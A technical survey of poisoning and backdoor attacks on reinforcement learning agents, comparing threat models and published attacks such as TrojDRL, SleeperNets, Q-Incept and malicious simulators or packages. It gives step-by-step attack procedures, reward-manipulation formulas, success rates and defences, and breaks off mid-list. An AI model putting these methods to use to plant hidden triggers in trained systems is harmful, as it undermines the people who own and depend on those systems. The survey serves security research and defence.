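# Control of the Learner versus Control of the Environment in Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning

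## How a reinforcement learner is trained and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use RL for self-driving vehicles, warehouse robots, stock trading and fine-tuning large language models.

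A poisoning attack corrupts the experience a reinforcement learner trains on, so that it ends up with behaviour its owner did not intend. The victim is the learner together with the party that trains it. In ordinary supervised learning, the training data are usually a fixed set of labelled examples that exists before training starts. A reinforcement learner produces its data during training, and its actions affect what it sees next, which gives an attacker more places to interfere. The attacker can interfere with the learner's stored data, reward calculation and updates, or with the environment where it practises. These attacks can require very different access. One attacker might have to break into a company's training machine, while another might only have to publish a robot simulator that the company then downloads. How worrying a published attack is therefore depends on the access it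 needs.

### The training loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard RL textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes a loop between an agent (the learner) and an environment, which comprises everything outside the agent. One turn of the loop, with the bookkeeping that training adds, runs as follows:

1. The environment is in some state, and the learner receives a description of it, such as a camera image, a set of joint angles or the text of a conversation so far.
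2. The learner picks an action according to its policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state.
3. The environment moves to a next state. The probabilities that govern this move are its dynamics.
4. A piece of code computes the reward for the step, a single number.
5. The training program stores the step: state, action, reward, next state.
6. At intervals the training program computes an update from the stored steps and changes the policy.

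*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), a study of hidden behaviour planted in RL agents, points out that deep Q-networks (DQN) keep past steps in a replay buffer, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses each fresh batch of experience directly. This report uses "replay buffer" for both the stored steps and the fresh batch, since the algorithm uses either one to compute its update.

An attacker can interfere at any of these points. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides a time step into four moments and places an attack at each. A state attack changes the environment, and with it the observation, the reward and the next state. An observation attack changes what the learner perceives but not the environment, so the learner chooses its action based on false information. An action attack replaces the chosen action before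 the environment carries it out, and a reward attack changes the number the learner receives. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) gives examples for a product recommendation system, in which an attacker raises a teenager's recorded age (state), inserts a fake item into the list of recommendations (action), or fakes a click (reward). Training adds two more points of attack, the store and the update.

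### The formal model, and a depot with two actions

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, R, T, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to state s′; several papers write P instead of T. The word "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The learner tries to maximise the expected discounted return:

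G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If the learner behaves as well as possible from then on, the value satisfies

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q\*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q\*.

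Some papers drop discounting and have the learner maximise average reward per step, which suits cyclic tasks such as inventory management. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach, and its extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, covers both average and discounted reward.

An attacker might change R or T, which both appear in the equation for Q\*, or the learner's records of its steps. A learner in training normally knows neither R nor T and has to estimate action values from these records, so false records will mislead it even if R and T are intact.

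A small example is useful for comparing attacks. The learner has only one state, a depot. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.5; both lead back to the depot, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Always choosing A yields a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Choosing B once and A from then on yields 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. So Q\*(depot, A) = 10 and Q\*(depot, B) = 9.5, and A is optimal. The attacker wants the learner to choose B every time, which would yield 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. This would halve the learner's return, but the attacker only has to overcome a difference of 0.5 between the action values.

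### Poisoning and attacks on a finished policy

Much of the older security research on RL studies policies that have finished training. In these test-time attacks, also called evasion attacks, the attacker alters the policy's observations so that it acts badly, but does not change the policy itself. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) includes in this group many studies in which small changes to high-dimensional observations cause neural-network policies to take harmful actions. McMahan and colleagues also work with a fixed policy. They prove that the attacker's best plan is then the solution of another, larger MDP, which the attacker can solve with standard planning or learning methods. Because the proof requires the victim's policy to stay fixed, it does not apply to a policy that is still being trained.

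The effects of poisoning persist after the attacker stops interfering. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. An attacker puts a second piece of cheese in the maze during training and later removes it, but the mouse keeps looking for it.

Poisoning an RL system is also harder than poisoning a fixed dataset. Sun and colleagues point out that the attacker can alter only the current batch of experience, because the learner has not yet generated the rest. The attacker cannot rely on immediate reward as a guide either. In one of their examples, an attacker trying to reduce the learner's reward steers it towards an action with a lower immediate reward, but that action leads to a state with a much higher reward.

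### What the attacker wants

Published attacks pursue one of three goals. The simplest is to make the victim's policy earn as little reward as possible. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the attacker corrupts rewards during training so that the agent learns a low-performing policy. Sun and colleagues argue that this is usually harder than it sounds without prior knowledge of the environment. The attacker must first discover the worst behaviour, which is itself a learning problem, and then steer the learner towards it.

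An attacker with a target policy wants the victim to behave in a specific way. When the victim plans from a given model, Rakhsha and colleagues count their attack as successful if the target policy beats every other policy by a chosen margin ε in the poisoned MDP. A victim that is still learning may never settle on one policy, so they instead measure the share of steps on which its action departs from the target, which the attacker tries to drive towards zero. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) prescribe actions only in selected states, which is more practical when there are very many states. In the depot, "always B" happens to be both the attacker's target and the worst policy available.

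A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the policy meets a trigger, such as a patch of odd pixels in the camera image. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea give the attacker two objectives: the victim should take the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger is present, and it should earn about as much on its normal task as a policy trained without interference. The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the attack works, and the benign return is the reward on the normal task. Continuous actions, such as motor forces, can't be matched exactly, so in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure how far the victim's action is from the attacker's. A backdoored learner at the depot would keep choosing A and collecting its 10, and would switch to B only when a certain mark appeared on the door. The attacker needs access during training to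 plant the behaviour and again afterwards to show the trigger.

### Access, knowledge and limits

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what it knows. Papers often shorten this to "white-box" or "black-box", but the meanings of these terms vary between papers. Sun and colleagues call an attacker white-box if it knows the learner's model, even if it knows nothing about the environment, while others also require knowledge of the environment. It is therefore safer to describe separately what the attacker can do, what it knows about the learner, and what it knows about the environment.

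An attacker with write access to a signal can alter it, while one with read access can only observe it. Rathbun and colleagues apply this distinction to rewards. Some backdoor attacks need to write rewards, and others also need to read them to find out which actions produced high rewards. The simulator attack that Rathbun and colleagues propose does neither.

According to *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022), earlier attacks on the environment assumed the attacker already knew how the agent learns, how the environment responds to actions, and how adjustable settings such as gravity or surface friction determine that response. Sun and colleagues grade attackers by what they know. An omniscient attacker knows everything, including the MDP. A monitoring attacker knows the algorithm, the earlier policies and the recorded experience, but not the MDP. A tapping attacker knows only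 the experience, which it intercepts between the learner and the environment.

An attacker's options depend on when it can interfere. It may alter the environment once, before training. It may have to interfere step by step while the learner is acting (an inner-loop attack), or it may edit recorded experience after an episode ends and before the update (an outer-loop attack). Xu, Wang and colleagues study an attacker that adjusts the environment at intervals, lets the victim learn in it for a while, and adjusts it again in response.

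Papers measure the attacker's budget in units that cannot be converted into one another. Sun and colleagues limit how many training iterations the attacker may touch and how much it may change in each. Rakhsha and colleagues add up the size of all changes to rewards or transition probabilities. Backdoor papers usually report a poisoning rate, which is the share of steps the attacker alters and does not measure how large each alteration is.

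Staying unnoticed also has several meanings. Rakhsha and colleagues define it as making small changes. McMahan and colleagues give the attacker a set of permitted manipulations, which can depend on what has just happened in the step, so that a false camera image has to resemble the true one. The backdoor papers mainly judge stealth by benign return, so a victim who tests the finished policy on its normal task will see nothing wrong. Benign return does not show whether someone inspecting the training data would notice the attack.

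In the published attacks, an attacker with less access does not necessarily need less knowledge. Rakhsha and colleagues show how an attacker can change only the dynamics, without touching the learner or its rewards. This attacker does not need to know the learner's algorithm, but it must know every reward and transition probability in the original MDP. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker that can change the rewards, which is more intrusive, but starts with no information about the environment or the learner. It first uses the rewards to make the victims explore on its behalf, then uses what it has learned to mount an attack nearly as efficient as the best fully informed one. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) falls between the two, assuming only that the attacker knows which next states are possible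 after each action, which it could learn by interacting with the environment before or during the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker writes | Prior knowledge of the environment | Knowledge of the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues | Rewards or dynamics | Complete | What it maximises, but not its algorithm |
| Xu and colleagues, 2021 | Dynamics | Complete | Varies, from algorithm and policy to observed behaviour only |
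| Xu and colleagues, 2022 | Environment settings that shape the dynamics | None | Observed behaviour only |
| Sun and colleagues | States, actions or rewards in the current batch | None | Algorithm and policy, or recorded experience only |
| *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* | Rewards | None | None at the start |

The attackers in the second and third rows have almost the same write access. The knowledge required changed within a year, because the later attacker infers what it needs by watching the victim's behaviour during training.

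### Two meanings of "environment poisoning"

Rakhsha and colleagues use "environment poisoning" for changes to the rewards, to the dynamics or, in the extended version, to both. This follows Sutton and Barto's textbook, which treats the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the same machine, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. On that view, an attacker who alters the reward alters the environment.

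Later authors narrowed the term "environment poisoning". Xu, Wang and colleagues confine their attack to the dynamics because rewards may depend on things an attacker can't reach, such as a robot's embedded sensors. By 2022 Xu, Qu and Rabinovich were listing reward poisoning and environment poisoning as separate categories. The way simulation software is built is a good reason to separate them. As Rathbun, Lin and colleagues describe, widely used robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive actions and return states, while the victim's own code computes the reward separately. A person who controls such a simulator controls T but may never see R. Under the older usage, a paper could demonstrate "environment poisoning" with an attacker who rewrites rewards, and a reader might wrongly conclude that a simulator's developer could do the same.

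An environment-only attack here means one that changes what the learner encounters in its environment but not its reward calculation, stored data or updates. Any attack that alters the reward counts as a reward attack, even if its authors call it something else. An environment-only attack can still lower the rewards a learner receives by sending it to places where the unaltered reward is low.

### Why access to the buffer includes the power of the environment

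An attacker who can overwrite every field of every stored step before the update uses it can imitate any altered environment. The attacker works out what steps the learner would have recorded there and puts them in the buffer in place of the real ones. Because the update uses only these steps, it changes the learner just as training in the altered environment would. The attacker's budget must allow that many changes. If the algorithm learns only from its current policy's own choices, the attacker must also be able to read that policy to invent believable actions in states the learner never visited. An intruder on the training machine could normally read it.

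An attacker who controls only the simulator cannot do everything that an attacker who controls the learner can. Whoever controls the simulator must choose each response before seeing what the learner does next, and may never see the reward. At the depot, a person with access to the buffer can change the recorded reward for action A from 1 to 0. The simulator's developer cannot change that reward, because the victim's own code assigns it. The developer can change only where an action leads or which action the simulator carries out.

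Sun and colleagues show that an attacker who swaps actions at the moment of execution can create the same false record as one who rewrites an action in the buffer, provided the policy gives every action some chance of being chosen. For example, suppose a depot simulator carries out B whenever the learner chooses A, and A whenever it chooses B. If the reward code scores the action actually carried out, the buffer will fill with records that give B a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0.5, even though the attacker has not touched it.

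People who only take part in an environment, such as another driver in traffic or a user typing to a chatbot, have even less power than its owner. The owner could simulate anything they do.

Sun and colleagues appear to rank these attacks differently. They call poisoning the MDP "more powerful and more difficult to defend against" than falsifying observations or actions. But their category includes rewriting the reward function, so it is wider than an environment-only attack, and their example, the attack by Rakhsha and colleagues, assumes complete knowledge of the MDP. Their point about defence is stronger. A learner can detect an edited action in its buffer by comparing the buffer with the actions it chose. If the simulator swapped the actions instead, the buffer still matches the learner's choices, so the comparison doesn't reveal the attack.

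## Attacks on stored experience and training software

In most published backdoor attacks on RL, the attacker can modify the experience the learner trains on. The attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the observations and alters the rewards for those steps, so that the target action appears to earn a high reward whenever the trigger is present. The attacks differ in how they set those rewards and in whether the attacker has to act during the episode.

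### Fixed rewards: TrojDRL and BadRL

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, demonstrated what they believe was the first backdoor attack on deep RL agents. Their victims learned Atari games with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good each state is. At regular intervals, the attacker stamped a 3 × 3 patch of pixels on the corner of the screen image. The attacker then set the reward to +1 if the victim took the target action and to −1 if it took any other action.

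The penalty matters as much as the bonus because actor-critic algorithms reinforce an action by its advantage, which is how much better it does than the average action in that state. If every action in a stamped image earned +1, the victim would learn that stamped images are good states, but no action would have an advantage over the others.

Suppose the attacker wants the learner at the depot from the previous section to choose B whenever a mark appears on the door. On a marked step, B earns 1 and A earns −1. After either action, the learner returns to the unmarked depot, which adds a discounted future value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. On a marked step, B is therefore worth 10 and A is worth 8, so the learner learns to choose B when the mark appears.

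Kiourti and colleagues tested two attackers, both of which can change the observations and rewards that the environment returns. The strong attacker works for a company to which the victim has outsourced its training, and it can also replace the victim's actions. It forces the target action on half of the poisoned steps and some other action on the rest. The weak attacker has built the training environment or tampered with it, and cannot replace actions. Because it can change rewards, it still has more power than an environment-only attacker.

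Across six games, the poisoned agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. The attacker needed to poison about 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025%. In Breakout, a normally trained agent shown the patch on every step lasted 723 steps on average before losing a life. The strong attacker's victim lasted 24 steps and the weak attacker's 26, so being able to replace actions gave the strong attacker almost no advantage in this game. Without the patch, both victims lasted slightly longer than the normal agent.

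Cui and colleagues extended the method in 2023 with BadRL. According to the SleeperNets paper by Rathbun and colleagues, the BadRL attacker first trains its own network to find the states where the target action would do the most harm, and poisons only those. It can also use the victim's policy network to design a more effective trigger. Unlike TrojDRL, BadRL requires access to the victim's task and, to design the trigger this way, to the victim's policy. Its selectiveness can also weaken the attack. In a simulated motorway merge, so few states qualified that the attacker poisoned almost nothing.

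### SleeperNets and the limits of fixed rewards

A fixed reward works at the depot because both actions lead to the same place. Rathbun and colleagues prove with two counterexamples that it can fail when actions have different consequences.

In one of them, the backdoor never forms. Let c be the size of the attacker's fixed reward. The target action leads to no further reward, while the alternative leads to a state called "Survive", which gives a reward of c on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target action in the triggered start state has a value of c. The alternative brings an immediate penalty of c, followed by discounted rewards of 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 9c, for a total of 8c, so the learner learns to choose the alternative. For any c the attacker fixes in advance, some environment has later rewards large enough to outweigh it.

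In the other counterexample, the attack worsens the victim's normal performance and might be detected as a result. A learner can reach a goal worth c by a fast route or by a slow one that passes through one more state. On the clean task, the fast route is better. During training, the attacker shows the trigger on a share β of all steps, and a learner that has learned the backdoor receives c each time, so every extra state on its route is worth βc on average. The slow route becomes better when the discount factor γ is greater than 1 − β. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, γ must be above 0.995, so in this example a low rate misleads only a learner that discounts the future very little.

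SleeperNets removes both problems by making the altered reward depend on what the future is worth. Let V(s) be the return that the current policy can expect from state s. The altered reward is:

- on a triggered step: 1 if the learner took the target action and 0 otherwise, minus γV(s′), where s′ is the next state;
- on a normal step that leads to a triggered state: the true reward, minus γV(s′), plus γ times the value s′ would have had without the trigger;
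- on every other step: the true reward.

The subtraction on a triggered step exactly cancels the future reward the learner expects. At the marked depot, the recorded reward is 1 − 9 = −8 for B and 0 − 9 = −9 for A. Once the learner adds the 9 it expects to collect afterwards, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0. Likewise, in the "Survive" example, the tempting future rewards no longer affect the learner's choice. Because of the adjustment on the step before, the learner has no reason to seek out or avoid triggered states.

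Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in the altered process, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there, and every normal state keeps the value it had before the attack. A policy is therefore optimal in the altered process only if it solves the clean task optimally and always takes the target action when it sees the trigger. The better the victim's algorithm is at finding optimal policies, the more reliably it will learn the backdoor. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally, and it applies to the optimal policy, which a neural network only approximates.

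A real attacker doesn't know V, so it waits for the episode to end and estimates V from what happened:

1. It picks a random share β of the recorded steps.
2. For each one, it adds up the discounted rewards recorded afterwards, which gives an estimate of the value of the state.
3. It inserts the trigger into the stored observation.
4. It sets the reward to +c if the recorded action is the target action and to −c if not, then subtracts the estimated value of the future. A setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of that value it subtracts.
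5. It adjusts the reward of the preceding step to compensate.
6. It leaves the edited episode for the victim's update.

SleeperNets is therefore an outer-loop attack, while TrojDRL is an inner-loop one. A TrojDRL victim acts on the stamped image, whereas a SleeperNets victim acts on the clean image and the attacker adds the trigger to the recorded image later.

Rathbun and colleagues compared the attacks on victims trained with PPO. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the benign return as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100%.

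| Task | Poisoning budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 0.5% | 100 / 99.0 | 57.2 / 91.4 | 0.2 / 100 |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.5% | 100 / 96.5 | 86.7 / 81.3 | 70.6 / 83.6 |
| Car Racing (video game) | 0.5% | 100 / 97.0 | 73.0 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 98.1 |
| Trade BTC (bitcoin trading) | 0.005% | 100 / 100 | 97.5 / 100 | 38.8 / 100 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 0.03% | 100 / 100 | 99.8 / 97.7 | 99.3 / 84.4 |
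| Q\*bert (Atari) | 0.03% | 100 / 100 | 98.4 / 100 | 47.2 / 100 |

These results use each attack's best settings and are averaged over three training runs. To keep the attackers' powers similar, the comparison uses a version of TrojDRL that cannot replace actions and a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger. TrojDRL does nearly as well as SleeperNets on the two Atari games, so testing only on Atari will make fixed rewards look more effective than they are. The attacker can also stop poisoning whenever the backdoor already works every time, which cut the actual poisoning rate to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on the trading task.

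SleeperNets gets its advantage from editing the record afterwards and from subtracting future value, and the importance of each varies by task. With α at 0, the attacker subtracts no future value, so its reward changes on triggered steps are the same size as TrojDRL's. On Highway Merge with c = 20, this version still succeeded 98.9% of the time, against 11.4% for TrojDRL, so editing the record afterwards was enough. On Car Racing, it succeeded only about 22% to 23% of the time, and the attacker needed the full subtraction to reach 100%.

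### Q-Incept: rewriting what the learner did

Subtracting the value of future rewards can produce rewards far outside the normal range. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato examined this in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2025, first released in 2024) using Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1. With no limit on their reward changes, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced values as high as +6 and as low as −5. A victim could detect this with a rule that flags any reward outside the normal range. Many training programs also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which would weaken the attack even if nobody suspected one.

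Both attacks fail in some environments when the rewards are kept within range. Suppose the target action ends the episode with no reward, while another action brings a reward of 1 on every later step, for a discounted return of 9 at a discount factor of 0.9. The attacker can raise the target action's reward to at most 1, so the victim still learns to prefer the other action. Forcing the victim to take the target action more often, as the strong TrojDRL attacker does, doesn't help, because the victim only gets more evidence that the action has a low return.

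Q-Incept instead changes the victim's recorded actions. The attacker looks for steps where the victim chose well, inserts the trigger, and relabels the action as the target action. The record then shows the target action leading to the results of the good action.

At the depot, swapping the labels A and B in the buffer has the same effect as the simulator that secretly swapped the two actions. The learner will estimate that B is worth 10 and A is worth 9.5. The victim's own code calculated every reward in the buffer, so checking the reward values would not reveal the swap. To plant a backdoor, the attacker would swap the labels only in records where it also adds the mark on the door.

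In the full attack, the attacker recognises good choices by training its own deep Q-network on the victim's unaltered experience. It uses the network to score each recorded action against the network's estimate of the average value, then mostly selects steps with very high or very low scores. On high-scoring steps, it writes in the target action. It sets the reward to the highest value seen so far if the record now shows the target action, and to the lowest if it shows any other. Low-scoring steps teach the victim that ignoring the trigger turns out badly. As before, the attacker also corrects the preceding reward, keeping it within the normal range.

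Rathbun and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this attack makes the target action optimal in every triggered state and leaves optimal behaviour elsewhere unchanged, without using out-of-range rewards. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the true action values, which the Q-network only approximates.

They then tested all three attacks on seven tasks with rewards confined to the normal range. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Q-Incept succeeded 100% of the time on Q\*bert, Frogger and Pacman, compared with 56%, 0% and 11% for SleeperNets and 23%, 4% and 14% for TrojDRL. All three attacks exceeded 99% on Breakout, which the researchers attribute to how little any single move matters in the game. On CAGE-2, a simulation of defending a computer network, Q-Incept reached 93% at a poisoning rate of 1%, while the other attacks stayed below 6%. Without the relabelling, Q-Incept also stayed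 below 5% on this task.

Highway Merge was the hardest task, with Q-Incept succeeding only 62% of the time even though the attacker poisoned 10% of steps. An attacker with a Q-network fully trained on the task beforehand reached 93%, which suggests that the ordinary attacker runs out of time to learn which actions are good. The attacker's extra learning also detectably slows training. On the researchers' desktop machine, training on Q\*bert ran at 730 steps a second under Q-Incept, against about 1,000 under the other two attacks.

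### What a victim can check

Q-Incept changes the recorded action in roughly half of the steps it poisons, and in about 87% by the end of training on CAGE-2. Comparing the buffer with a log of the learner's choices would therefore reveal many mismatches. The victim has to keep that log on a different machine, because an intruder who can edit the buffer could probably edit a log on the same one.

Defences that examine only the finished policy have had mixed results. Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, a tool that reconstructs triggers in image classifiers. It recovered something close to the real trigger when the backdoor had a single target action, but failed when the trigger caused random actions. They also tried grouping the network's internal activations to find the poisoned examples, but these were too few (20,000 among 80 million) to form a separate group.

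Another defence, state sanitisation, uses a set of clean observations to filter unusual patterns out of each new observation. Against an ordinary trigger, it cut Q-Incept's success rate to 18% while the agent still played well. Rathbun and colleagues then ran the filter themselves and trained the backdoor to respond to the part of the trigger that remained. After that, no filter setting both stopped the backdoor and preserved the agent's performance. The attacker has to know which defence the victim will use, but the result shows that filtering observations is a weak substitute for protecting the training data. The researchers recommend isolating the training system to defend against both SleeperNets and Q-Incept.

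### Attacks through a software package or a model file

An attacker may not need to break into the training machine if the victim installs the attacker's code on it. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) propose attacks at two points in the development of an RL model, which runs from downloading code and libraries through training to packaging the model file.

TrojanentRL targets the rollout buffer, the component that stores new experience until the next policy update. The attacker publishes a tampered version of it in a public code repository. Developers rarely inspect or alter such components, because small changes can harm training. The tampered buffer contains code that detects a white pixel in the corner of an image and changes observations and rewards to steer what the policy learns. Any model trained with this buffer acquires the backdoor, even if the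 victim changes the network's design and retrains from scratch.

For this reason, Vyas and colleagues call TrojanentRL robust against every defence based on retraining. They base this claim on the attack's design and assume that the victim retrains with the same tampered package, so their argument does not cover retraining with a clean buffer.

InfrectroRL needs no access to training or training data. The attacker takes a finished model, edits some of its weights, and uploads it to a repository under a name much like the original's. The edits modify one neuron in each layer of the network. The first neuron is changed to respond only to a few trigger pixels. The attacker chooses the pixel values that activate it most, then adjusts it to stay almost inactive unless the image closely matches those values. The later neurons amplify the signal until the network selects the target action over all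 others. The attack takes minutes of computing. It produces the same kind of backdoor as poisoning, but falls outside this report's definition of poisoning because the victim has already finished learning.

Vyas and colleagues tested the attacks on six Atari games. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the benign return relative to a clean model, both as percentages.

| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
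|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.9 / 98.7 | 100 / 99.7 | 97.2 / 100 | 99.3 / 100 |
| Breakout | 26.9 / 94.9 | 89.9 / 95.4 | 29.9 / 97.8 | 99.9 / 100 |
| Q\*bert | 32.9 / 78.0 | 49.8 / 75.6 | 31.3 / 89.5 | 100 / 85.2 |
| Space Invaders | 26.8 / 95.5 | 99.8 / 78.7 | 23.5 / 98.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Seaquest | 99.5 / 76.2 | 100 / 92.3 | 96.7 / 75.8 | 100 / 87.3 |
| Beam Rider | 100 / 90.0 | 100 / 95.2 | 100 / 91.3 | 100 / 94.4 |

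TrojanentRL largely shares TrojDRL's method and performs about as well, but on three of the games its victim takes the target action less than a third of the time. InfrectroRL's victim takes it almost every time. However, taking the target action doesn't always do the most damage. In Space Invaders, InfrectroRL's trigger lowered the score by 73%, while BadRL's lowered it by 96%.

Vyas and colleagues report a 27% success rate for TrojDRL on Breakout, where Kiourti and colleagues reported at least 99% and Rathbun and colleagues measured 99.8%. Their training set-ups differ, and any of those differences might explain the gap. Until someone explains it, comparing attacks within one paper is more reliable than comparing them across papers.

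InfrectroRL also got past two defences, SHINE and BIRD, that repaired agents with TrojDRL backdoors. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent with a TrojDRL backdoor averaged 20.9 after treatment with SHINE, while one with an InfrectroRL backdoor averaged −20.4, losing almost every point. In Breakout, the TrojDRL agent averaged 330 and the InfrectroRL agent averaged 5.

### Does an outer-loop attack need more access?

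When Rathbun and colleagues introduced SleeperNets in 2024, they wrote that outer-loop attacks need "the same level of adversarial access" as inner-loop ones, and repeated the claim in the Q-Incept paper. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), largely the same group called outer-loop attacks more pervasive and noted that these attacks often need memory-level access to the training machine.

SleeperNets didn't change between these statements. The 2024 paper already assumed, for both inner-loop and outer-loop attacks, that the attacker had infiltrated the machine where the agent trains. Such an intruder can see and edit each step as it happens, or can just as easily wait and edit the whole episode. The 2024 claim is correct for this intruder, and the outer-loop attack makes better use of the same access.

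An inner-loop attack doesn't always need an intruder, though. TrojDRL's weak attacker acts only through a tampered environment that returns observations and rewards, and it did almost as well as the strong attacker on Breakout. The weak attacker could not have run SleeperNets, because an environment can't revise a reward it has already returned. An environment also can't add a trigger to an observation the victim has already acted on, or rewrite the victim's record of its own action, as Q-Incept does. By 2026 the group was studying attackers who control only a simulator, and for them the two kinds of attack are very different. This later description is the better guide to the least access each attack needs.

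The same distinction weakens a claim by Vyas and colleagues that all earlier backdoor attacks on deep RL require full access to the training process. They list "direct RAM manipulation" among the unrealistic demands, which is a fair objection to an attacker who must edit a running program's memory, but they overlook TrojDRL's weak attacker. Their table also lists knowledge of the environment's dynamics as a requirement for SleeperNets, although its attacker works only from recorded episodes.

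TrojanentRL doesn't reduce what the attacker's code has to do. The code still runs inside the victim's training program, and the same table lists it as modifying states, actions and rewards. The difference is that the victim installs the code voluntarily. A tampered buffer installed this way could in principle also run an outer-loop attack, because it already holds the episodes that such an attack edits. Isolating the training machine would keep out an intruder but wouldn't stop a malicious package that the owner had installed. To guard against such packages, Vyas and colleagues recommend verifying the integrity of software components and tracking where models come from.

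## Attacks on the reward signal

An attacker who cannot reach the learner's stored experience may still be able to change its rewards. The learner's observations, its actions and their consequences all stay genuine. Most of the attacks below change each reward as the learner receives it, but SleeperNets changes rewards after the episode, so it needs access to the buffer.

### The smallest change that works

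An attacker with a target policy looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes that policy better than every other policy by a margin ε. The margin matters because a learner may learn a policy that is only close to the best.

At the depot, A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's. To make the learner prefer B, the attacker can raise B's reward by more than 0.5, lower A's by more than 0.5, or split the change between them. It must do this at every visit, because a learner that kept receiving the true rewards would correct its estimates.

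Raising B's reward is expensive. Once the attack works, the learner chooses B almost every time, and the attacker has to pay for the change on almost every step. If it lowers A's reward instead, it pays only when the learner tries A. Many attacks therefore leave the rewards for target actions alone. Rakhsha and colleagues found the exact solution under this restriction, and *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* builds on it. For each non-target action a in state s, the attacker subtracts

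δ(s, a) = max(0, Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ).

Here V(s) is the return from following the target policy, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a once and following the target policy afterwards. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is what the learner would gain by deviating. The last term adds the margin, where ε is measured in reward per step. The quantity μ is the share of time, discounted like the rewards, that the learner spends in s if it always chooses a there and follows the target policy elsewhere. A deviation in a rarely visited state has little effect on the total return, so the attacker must penalise it more heavily to create the same overall margin.

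Always choosing B at the depot is worth 5, and choosing A once before returning to B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The learner never leaves the depot, so μ is 1 and the attacker subtracts 0.5 + ε from A's reward. With ε = 0.1, A's recorded reward falls from 1 to 0.4.

In this attack, how much the attacker must change the rewards depends on how often the learner still tries A. A no-regret learner, whose average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero as training continues, chooses A on an ever smaller share of steps. The average change per step therefore also shrinks towards zero, so efficient learners require the least tampering.

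### What an attacker gains by watching the learner

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that can change each reward by at most Δ. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and updates one entry after each step.

A change of at most Δ to every reward can move an action value by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). By raising one value and lowering another, the attacker can close a gap of at most twice that. Let g be the largest gap, across the states the attacker cares about, between the value of the best action and the value of the attacker's preferred action. Zhang and colleagues prove two thresholds:

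- If Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2, the attacker cannot make the learner keep to the target policy.
- If Δ is above (1 + γ)g/2, a fixed change to the reward function is enough to make it do so.

At the depot, g is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.475. The proofs don't determine whether attacks between them succeed. In this small case, an attacker who lowers A and raises B by slightly more than 0.25 each makes B the better action, so attacks can succeed below the upper threshold. Zhang and colleagues found the same in their experiments. Their main test environment is a row of five states in which every move gives a reward of -0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1. The attacker wants a learner in the leftmost state to keep walking left into the wall. The thresholds there are 0.0069 and 0.132, and attacks succeeded with Δ at 0.1.

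A fixed change to the reward function is a non-adaptive attack, because it does not depend on the learner's current estimates. The learner has to discover the altered rewards by exploring. If it explores by taking occasional random actions, the time it needs to try every action in every state can grow exponentially with the number of states.

An adaptive attacker reads the learner's table at every step and works as follows:

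1. It lists the states where it wants a particular action and starts with the one farthest from the learner's starting point.
2. It rewards moves that bring the learner closer to that state and penalises other moves.
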